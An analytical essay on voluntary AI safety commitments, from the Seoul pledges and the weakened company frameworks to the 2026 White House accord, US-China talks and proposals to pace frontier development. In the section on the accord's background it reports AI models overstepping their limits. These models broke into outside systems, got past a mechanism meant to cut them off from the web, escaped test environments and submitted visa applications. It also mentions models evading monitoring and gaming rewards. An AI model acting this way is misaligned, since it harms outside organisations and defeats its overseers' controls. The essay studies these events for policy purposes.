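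It is much less clear that signing made companies safer. The Future of Life Institute had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 measures, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The measures cover much that the Seoul commitments do not, such as the harm a company's products already do and its work for armed forces. The top grade, A+, is worth 4.3 points.

| Company | Framework before Seoul | Signed the Seoul commitments | Framework published by June 2026 | Overall score and grade |
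|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | No | Yes | No | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | No | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | No | Yes | No | 0.33 (F) |

The seven signatories average 1.45 points and the two companies that didn't sign average 0.67. But without the three that had frameworks before Seoul, the signatories average 0.80, and a difference of 0.13 points between four companies and two is too small to mean anything. On safety frameworks alone, xAI got a D for the one it had published, and Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D- without having published any.

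Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for drastic action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several of the experts who grade the companies share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, which Mistral does so that business customers can add their own safety controls. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey, so they may have lost points for practices they had not made public. These are good reasons to doubt the exact scores, but they do not explain why Mistral had not published a document that it promised in 2024.

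### What the frameworks commit companies to

The nine new documents are a modest achievement if they don't restrict what companies do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

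Nuclear power companies have had decades to develop these practices, so low scores are unsurprising. But an AI company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the companies could have promised much more without inventing new practices. Stelling and colleagues judged only the written frameworks, and some companies may do more or less than theirs require.

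The frameworks are weakest on the central promise made in Seoul, to set thresholds for intolerable risk. No company scored 25 percent or more for defining how much risk it would accept. Most frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without conditions an outsider could check. Infosecurity Magazine reported in May 2024 that the thresholds were to be decided in France, but the Paris summit ended without an agreed set. Most companies also write that they "may consider" steps such as stopping development, and leave the final decision to their own executives. A company with such a framework could continue with almost any model and still say it had kept its pledge.

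Leading developers did not always make the strongest promises. G42 scored 38 percent on risk governance, compared with 35 for OpenAI and 12 for Google DeepMind, partly because it promises an annual outside audit. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies with less capable models may face less pressure to carry out their commitments. If so, G42 could more easily adopt a stricter framework because it was less likely to build a model dangerous enough to trigger it.

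### Later pledges in China, Paris and New Delhi

In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, announced their own voluntary safety commitments. They had more to fear from their government than Western companies did from theirs. Since 2023, China has required companies that offer AI services to the public to remove illegal content, correct the models that produced it and report it to the authorities. But these rules mainly cover chatbot output, so a company can satisfy them without deciding what to do if a model could help build a weapon or escape its control. The Future of Life Institute's graders thought the scores of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai mostly reflected national regulation rather than the companies' own efforts.

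The threat behind the American commitments had disappeared by the time of the Paris summit, because President Trump had cancelled Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025. About 60 countries and organisations signed the Paris declaration, which was mostly about making AI open, inclusive and sustainable, but the United States and Britain refused. China signed, although it had not joined the Seoul Declaration, the governments' separate statement of May 2024, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI companies, had both signed at Bletchley, but only one of them signed at each of the next two summits.

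The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* counts 89 signatories to the declaration from the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes its principles as voluntary. Leading AI companies separately made the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to PTI's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026), the companies promised to help governments understand how people use AI, to inform policy on subjects such as jobs, and to test their models in more languages and settings. Neither commitment would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, although Fortune (2026) called them "a pair of safety commitments".

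These promises also do badly on the prior-trend test. Anthropic had been publishing data on how people use its models for a year before the summit, and any company that wants customers in India has a commercial reason to test its models in Indian languages.

The number of governments signing rose from 28 at Bletchley to 89 in New Delhi, but governments asked less of AI companies at the summits after Seoul. This fits Segerson and Miceli's theory, in which companies facing a weak threat sign only promises that are easy to keep.

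### How long the promises lasted

Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence three weeks before Biden left office, so their average of 53 percent measures what companies did while the original threat was still in place. The Trump administration ended the American threat by cancelling the order, but it never released the companies from their commitments. Companies still met the Seoul deadline three weeks later, perhaps because the European threat remained, or because they had already done most of the work.

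Companies later weakened the promises in their frameworks, mostly by revising them. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's framework. In February 2025 the company committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some emergencies. By August it had removed the commitment to outside testing and said only that it "may notify" law enforcement.

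Google DeepMind made similar changes between the second and third versions of its framework. In the second version, one threshold was a model that could speed up AI research to, for example, twice its pace in 2020 to 2024. The third version refers to a substantial acceleration compared with the past, without giving a number. The company also allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. If several companies do this, each can relax its standards because another has.

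Outsiders are less likely to notice a company rewriting a promise than breaking one, because the company still complies with the latest version. Some revisions may be sensible, since companies wrote the first frameworks for dangers that nobody had yet seen. But neither xAI nor Google DeepMind clearly justified these changes, so outsiders can't tell what the companies learned, if anything. The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally, the most demanding part of their Seoul commitments.

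Companies also sometimes delayed their safety reports. They had promised in the White House commitments to publish reports on significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety report about three weeks later. Google described the early release as experimental, and the commitments did not define "release" precisely enough to settle whether it had broken its promise.

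Companies seem to have done better at keeping their promise to share information about risks. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, signed an agreement to tell one another about security flaws, threats and dangerous new abilities in their models. The Forum announced in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but did not say which companies had shared what. This promise is easier to keep because a company that warns its rivals can expect warnings in return.

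### From pledges to laws

Defenders of voluntary commitments can accept nearly all of these criticisms and still argue that the commitments were worth making, because their purpose was to settle what a safety framework is and what it should contain so that legislators could later require one. That is roughly what happened. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, the Seoul signatories promised similar documents in May 2024, and by the end of 2025 both the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 required large developers to have them.

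The commitments also made it harder for companies to oppose such laws. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company adopts a measure, others can no longer easily claim that it is impractical. A company that had promised a framework in Seoul could hardly tell California's legislators that writing one was impossible. The laws seem to have improved the frameworks in some ways. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller versions of these legally required documents as American and European deadlines approached. During the same period, the companies were weakening their promises to pause, which no law required.

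But this defence overstates the effect of the pledges made to governments. Legislators could have copied Anthropic's policy without a summit. The Seoul summit did spread the idea from three companies to twelve and give it wider political standing, which probably made legislation easier but may not have been essential.

The frameworks' vagueness also carried over into the laws. Stelling and colleagues note that California's law leaves it unclear what would count as violating a framework. Legislators who build on voluntary commitments therefore have to add their own minimum requirements.

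Future pledges could be easier to check. Wang and colleagues recommend that governments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept a promise, direct each promise at the companies it suits, and have companies publish a progress report, for example after six months. They found that the White House had already done some of this in its 2024 commitments against sexual abuse images.

### The United States and China

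These pledges can do little to ease an American developer's fear that Chinese rivals will carry on while it holds back. A joint statement by the American and Chinese governments might ease it, because each has power over its own companies. In November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement applied to armed forces rather than companies, and neither military was known to want AI to control that decision.

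Talks between China and the United States became more regular in 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries held a first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade negotiations. Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) describes the Chinese statement as light on details and says the summit produced no major breakthrough, though some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating.

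If an AI agent from one country accidentally broke into the other's power grid, officials could use an incident channel to explain what had happened before anyone mistook it for an attack. But the channel does nothing to slow companies down, and neither government threatened to penalize developers that caused incidents.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons but vaguer, since a human can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

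BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders also agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. If those guardrails applied to companies, they would be the first US-China commitment to do so, but it is unclear what they would require. One reason not to expect much is that the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting, according to the same article. Another is that Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

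These talks would have shown an American developer that the two governments were willing to discuss AI risks, but not whether Z.ai or DeepSeek would hold back a dangerous model. In an opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

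## The White House accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is the closest thing in AI to the Plaza communiqué. The leading American developers had already signed it when Abiri asked what developers must do before a release, and it partly answers that question. Subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", it has one page of text followed by a page of signatures. President Trump signed it along with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI.

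### What the companies signed

Most of the text appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as they should, both in training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking into other systems.
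2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. A committee of independent directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Publicly traded American companies check their accounts in much the same way, with financial controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of the board. But the law enforces those checks. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made it a crime for executives to knowingly certify false accounts and created a public body to inspect the auditors. Accountants also have detailed, long-established standards to audit against.

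AI auditors have much less guidance to work from. In 2025, a startup called AIUC released a framework for AI safety audits, with input from several AI companies and more than 250 executives of large firms (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly and write their own standards, but did not commit to using AIUC's framework.

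Under the accord, the auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are meant to do. A company with weak controls could therefore pass, as long as they worked as designed. None of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings, or to hold back a model if the auditor finds a serious problem.

Only one sentence, near the end of the accord, hints at an obligation stronger than Trump's "morally binding": "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The signatories added that they were committed to the steps whether or not the law required them.

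### The incidents behind it

The clause about hacking followed a summer in which AI agents repeatedly broke into other organisations' systems. Mascellino links the clause to disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models entered outside systems without permission during tests. It said the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed that models had got out of their test environments. One OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI said in August that this model had got past a mechanism meant to cut it off from the web.

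According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

These incidents put pressure on the White House that forecasts of catastrophe had not. Trump could call a forecast a hoax, but the companies had admitted to the break-ins, and the victims were real organisations. Executives and staff at the same companies were also calling for slower development, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. An accord on controls let the administration respond to the incidents without slowing development.

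The incidents also show which of the four layers matter most. OpenAI already had a control meant to isolate its model, so a promise to have controls would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. An outside auditor might have found the weakness first. If executives ignored warnings from their own staff, the fourth layer is the relevant one, because it lets safety teams and auditors reach the board. But the breaches happened even though OpenAI has had a board committee on safety since 2024. A committee can act on a warning only if somebody passes it on and the directors are willing to overrule the executives.

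### From the signing to the December deadlines

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, from 2017 to 2020. Three other officials help him lead the group: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, among its members.

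In an interview quoted by Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026), Clayton said the task force's purpose was to make sure that "we stay the leaders in superintelligence" and that Americans' interests come first. He also said it would prevent overregulation that stifles innovation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). This would have reassured a developer that feared new rules.

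The task force's first action was sterner. A State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test, and in response the task force told AI companies to report any such behaviour and correct it immediately. Its leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", and that late reports and inadequate fixes would not be tolerated either. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

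*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. This began a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The task force asked the president's science advisers to report on risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, risks from biology and other technology with military uses, and risks to human control of the models.

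Two other tasks from that meeting relate directly to the accord: Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, took charge of a working group on carrying it out, and Michael began to set up a system for companies to warn the government of breaches and hacks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that attendees did not discuss any new laws or rules.

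The accord had no deadlines for the first nine weeks after it was signed. On 3 December, the task force met the six companies and they agreed on a timetable. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, took its place at the meeting. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on boards is weaker, since the companies "will aim" to have a committee of independent directors meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

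Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that companies face no penalty for missing the deadline. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 30 December, meet the 31 December deadline, and receive its first report in 2028.

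Still, a deadline makes it easier to see when a company has done nothing. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. The Seoul commitments of 2024 also had a deadline but no penalty, and all six companies that signed the accord had published their safety frameworks by around the Seoul deadline.

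### Compared with the Plaza Accord

| | Plaza Accord, 1985 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Traders did not expect the announcement | The companies had agreed to the text |
| Earlier US policy | Dropped, after four years of refusing to manage the dollar | Mostly kept, with no new rules |
| Parties | Five governments | Six American companies and the president |
| Aim | A lower dollar, which anyone could check in the market | Models that work "as intended", with no agreed measure |
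| Threat | More dollar sales, by central banks able to start at once | Possible laws, which Congress would have to pass |
| First visible action | Official dollar sales within a day | A task force after five days, deadlines after nine weeks |

Surprise mattered in 1985 because the price of the dollar did not yet reflect the new American policy. The companies in 2026 already knew what they had promised, but they could still learn about the government's intentions. In September, Trump dismissed the industry's safety warnings. Two weeks later he signed a document that calls controls and audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". That was a change of tone, and the October warning went further.

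The accord was a much smaller reversal than James Baker's on the dollar. AI developers learned that the president was content to let them police themselves, and Clayton's remarks about overregulation suggested the same. The accord may therefore have made developers less afraid of a penalty.

In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to delay a model, if the chance of a penalty fell from 10 to 5 percent, the developer would still hire an auditor but would agree to wait only if it was certain that its rivals would wait too. The same accord could therefore get every signatory to hire an auditor and make all of them less willing to delay a release. The percentages are invented, and nobody has measured how developers' expectations changed.

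The threat in the text is also odd, because a company that ignored the accord would face a law requiring what it had already promised. Suppose the four layers cost a company $20 million, and the same steps under a law would cost $25 million because of inspections and paperwork. A company that cared only about cost would keep its promise only if it thought the law otherwise had at least an 80 percent chance of passing. Even then, one company keeping its promise might not prevent a law for the whole industry.

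So the sentence about codifying these steps is too weak to explain why six companies signed. They may have feared a much harsher law, or wanted to reassure customers. Huang told the gathering that "safety is how trust is earned", which is a good reason for a chip seller to support audits even if no law is coming. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the agreement legal force, but it had made little progress on this by early December.

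The October warning is closer to the threat at the Plaza because some of the people who made it have powers they could use without Congress. The Pentagon could move contracts to other suppliers. Ferguson's agency, the FTC, can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has treated broken public promises as deception. It accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises and placed it under an order in 2012, and in 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion for violating that order. A first offence usually brings an order rather than a fine, and the FTC would have to show that a broken promise misled consumers about something that mattered to them. The task force has not threatened to use either power against a company that misses a date in the accord.

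Such a threat is less credible with Michael responsible for it. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the administration is divided over AI. Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent encourage some oversight, while Michael and Sacks worry that it could slow development or protect the biggest companies from competition. To predict whether the government would act in January, a developer would have to guess which side was winning. Traders in 1985 had an easier task because the Treasury secretary had called for a lower dollar.

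Five governments were enough at the Plaza because the market followed them, but other AI developers have no similar reason to follow the six companies. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though both had signed the 2023 commitments. No developer from outside the United States signed either, which leaves out DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral. These absences matter less for audits than they would for limits on training.

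The lack of a measure could be the easiest of these differences to fix. Michael's reporting system could count how often models get into outside systems without permission, much as American factories have to report their toxic emissions. The count could be misleading, because a company that looked harder for incidents would report more of them. The government could partly correct for this by counting the incidents that companies found themselves separately from those that victims found.

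### What the accord changed

The companies were already doing much of what they promised. Deutscher reports that they had adopted several of the practices before signing, and that the leading developers already had controls like those in the first layer.

The government had also begun reviewing models before the accord. According to Curi, the Commerce Department runs a voluntary review of new models and has used it for the top models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This is arguably a stronger check than anything in the accord, because the government examines the model directly instead of relying on an auditor chosen by the developer.

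State law accounts for some of the rest. Large developers already have to report serious incidents in California, and New York's shorter reporting deadline takes effect on 1 January 2027. A company that improves its incident reporting that month may be doing so because of New York's deadline.

The accord is most likely to have a real effect through the outside auditor. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and an auditor hired in December 2026 could report a year earlier. The gain would be smaller if some companies had already planned to hire an auditor early to prepare for the Illinois law, if the audits, which have no end date, aren't finished in 2027, or if the auditors have too little access to find much. But if all six companies have a serious audit in 2027, the accord will deserve a good part of the credit.

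The cause of the December deadlines is harder to identify. By then Democrats had won control of both houses of Congress from January, and the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. Either could have made the companies more willing to accept deadlines. The task force had also existed for two months and had a working group to carry out the accord, so the timetable may simply have been the next item on its agenda.

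The accord was not meant to slow AI, so it should not count as evidence that a joint statement can. No signatory agreed to train or release models more slowly. On the day of the signing, OpenAI presented products meant to let AI work more independently, and Trump promised not to "stifle" the technology. Describing the administration's common position a week later, Kupor said that "we need to win". Amodei, the best-known advocate of slower development among the signatories, called the accord "a start".

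### Responsibility or self-policing

The administration saw the accord as settling who is responsible for safety. Sacks credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility". Kupor defended the lack of new rules by arguing that the worst mistake would be to regulate as if knowledge about AI were fixed. His argument is close to Tim Wu's case for threats over rules, and it has the same weakness when applied to AI, because no federal agency has the general power to carry out the threat.

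Kupor and other officials argue more convincingly that outside audits and reports to boards carry serious consequences under securities law. Suppose an auditor tells a company's directors that its controls can't stop a model from hacking other companies, and the directors do nothing and leave the finding out of what they tell investors. If such an attack happens and the share price falls, shareholders can sue, with the auditor's report as evidence. The directors would know this when they read the report. By December this applied most directly to Google, Meta, Nvidia, SpaceX and Anthropic, which had publicly traded shares. OpenAI was still private, though fraud rules also cover privately sold shares.

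But securities law protects investors from being misled, so a company can satisfy it by disclosing a danger without reducing it. Anthropic's leaked prospectus, for example, warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and the company still went public in November. The prospect of lawsuits could even make audits worse, because a company that fears written evidence may ask the auditor a narrower question.

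Critics see the accord as the government handing its job to the companies. Basu writes that it "formalizes industry self-regulation" as Washington's response to a run of alarming safety failures, and sums up its terms as telling the companies to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Trump would probably accept that description, since he praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but he and the critics disagree about whether it will work.

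The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which went for years without outside checks, is a bad precedent for the accord. The accord is better designed in that it calls for an outside auditor from the beginning. Whether the auditor makes much difference depends on details the companies had not settled by early December.

Several of those details should be visible by the end of January 2027:

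| What to look for | If companies have accepted responsibility | If the accord is mostly for show |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | A firm with relevant expertise and no other business with the company | A consultant that already depends on the company for work |
| Scope of the audit | Access to unreleased models and staff, with a date for the first report | A review of the company's documents, with no date |
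| Control standards | Tests and limits that an outsider could check | The existing safety framework in new words |
| Board committee | It meets on time and gets something changed, such as a release date | It postpones the meeting, or meets and changes nothing |
| A missed deadline | The administration names the company or reconsiders a contract | Officials say nothing |
| A new incident | The company reports it promptly and explains the cause | The victim or the press reveals it first |

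All six companies will probably announce an auditor by the deadline or within a few weeks of it. Companies of this size can easily afford one, and any that failed to hire one would stand out among only six. The announcements will therefore be little evidence of which view is right. The terms of the audits will be better evidence, though companies may keep them confidential. If they do, outsiders will have to rely on the auditors to disclose what they had access to.

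The administration's response to a missed date would be the best evidence of whether the threat was real. If every company meets every date, it will still be unclear in January whether the government was prepared to punish anyone. Companies are most likely to miss the date for the board meeting, because they promised only to aim for it, and the administration could excuse a company that held the meeting in March.

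A delayed release would be stronger evidence than any of the documents, because it would cost the company money. But a delay is unlikely by the end of January, because the companies have until then just to write their minimum standards, and an auditor hired in late December would have had about a month to work. The task force is due to finish around 12 February, so the companies will write their standards before they know whether the government plans to require them.

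## Developers' own calls for a coordinated slowdown

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that leading researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the letter, but Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company who did. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, that same month.

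The signatories had little to threaten developers with. They wrote that governments should impose a moratorium if developers did not quickly agree to a pause, but no government had offered to impose one. Over the next six months, no leading developer announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, which it later said outperformed GPT-4 on most tests, and Musk launched xAI in July. OpenAI came closest to doing what the letter asked. Sam Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he gave no sign that the letter had changed its plans.

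Dario Amodei of Anthropic still argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks an extra year or two would be very valuable now. This is a reasonable argument about research, but in 2023 companies also had more to fear from rivals than from the letter's signatories.

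### Promises to stop at a danger threshold

A developer can also promise to stop if its models become too dangerous. In the first versions of their safety frameworks, Anthropic said it would pause training whenever its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures, and OpenAI promised not to develop a model further if its risk was still "critical" after safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached a warning level before protections were ready, it would pause the work or take other precautions.

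These promises were cheap to make while the thresholds were far off. As models got closer to them, all three companies gave themselves ways out:

| Date | Company | New condition |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Its use of some protections might depend on whether other developers used them too |
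| April 2025 | OpenAI | It might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | It would delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe significant |

OpenAI attached conditions to its exception, including that it would announce any change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's 2026 revision went further and dropped the general promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

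Most of the developers' conditional promises allow a company to back out if a rival behaves badly, so one careless developer can release all the others. Each company also decides for itself whether a rival has been careless enough. A promise to stop if rivals stop could instead help companies slow down together, because none of them would have to accept the disadvantage of stopping first.

When Anthropic dropped its promise, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also learned that the company best known for caution did not expect to hold back alone, which gave them less reason to hold back themselves. But they may have learned little if they had never believed that Anthropic would stop. There is no direct evidence that any of the three companies changed its clause because another had.

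### "Pacing the Frontier"

In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, many employees of frontier AI companies warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that models could then improve faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

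akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, in a copy of the list saved that day. An employee who signs anonymously risks nothing, but also puts no reputation behind the request. The signatories also did not threaten to resign if their employers ignored them. Such a threat can be powerful. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

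The signatories also disagreed about what they wanted. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who didn't know what form the tools should take. It also quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

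The companies' replies were friendly. Reuters reports that Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools, while OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI at some point. According to Axios, Altman also said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, so the statement put little pressure on OpenAI.

The statement may have been more useful as a way for companies to learn about one another. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Each company knew that its rivals had seen the same list of names. But signing only showed that these people wanted the option of slowing down, and a company can want that option while planning to be the last to slow down.

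### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's answer

The proposals became more specific in the autumn. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on 6 September that laboratories could not safely keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer" and that voluntary commitments should become compulsory. However, The Rundown AI points out that he gave no number that would trigger a pause. A week later, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek an international agreement. He committed Anthropic to the evaluators at once. Altman and Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

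Pachocki suggested a measure on 22 November, and on 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as people became more confident in safety techniques, and that a developer would have to show its safeguards worked before crossing a limit.

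Pachocki's measure is called perplexity. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text. It gives every possible fragment a probability. If it gave the actual next fragment a probability of p, its loss is −ln(p), which is near zero for a confident correct prediction. Researchers average this over a long test text to get the pretraining loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely fragments the model is choosing between.

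OpenAI tests its models on its own private code, which it keeps out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7) on this code. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once their loss reached about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR researchers calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year.

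Anthropic answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but objected to relying on loss for a limit. Loss takes no account of the next stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. Kaplan compared several models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

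| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models had the same problem. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

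Kaplan also warned that developers could change the loss figure by how they set up training and testing, and that a limit on pretraining would push them toward reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning trains a model to earn rewards, and the model may learn to earn them in ways its developer did not want.

The two companies disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and had himself listed advances outside pretraining as a difficulty. Kaplan wants to add measures of general capability, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Neither company has named a number at which it would stop.

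### Why a shared measure matters

In 1985, anyone could check the price of the dollar by trying to buy some, so no central bank could have reported a false one. AI developers have no comparable number. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. If both companies agreed to stop at a loss of 0.7, they would stop at different points.

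In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an outside body could easily solve this problem by making one test for everyone. The body would have to keep the test secret so that developers couldn't train on the answers. It would also need access to versions of models from before reinforcement learning, which developers rarely release.

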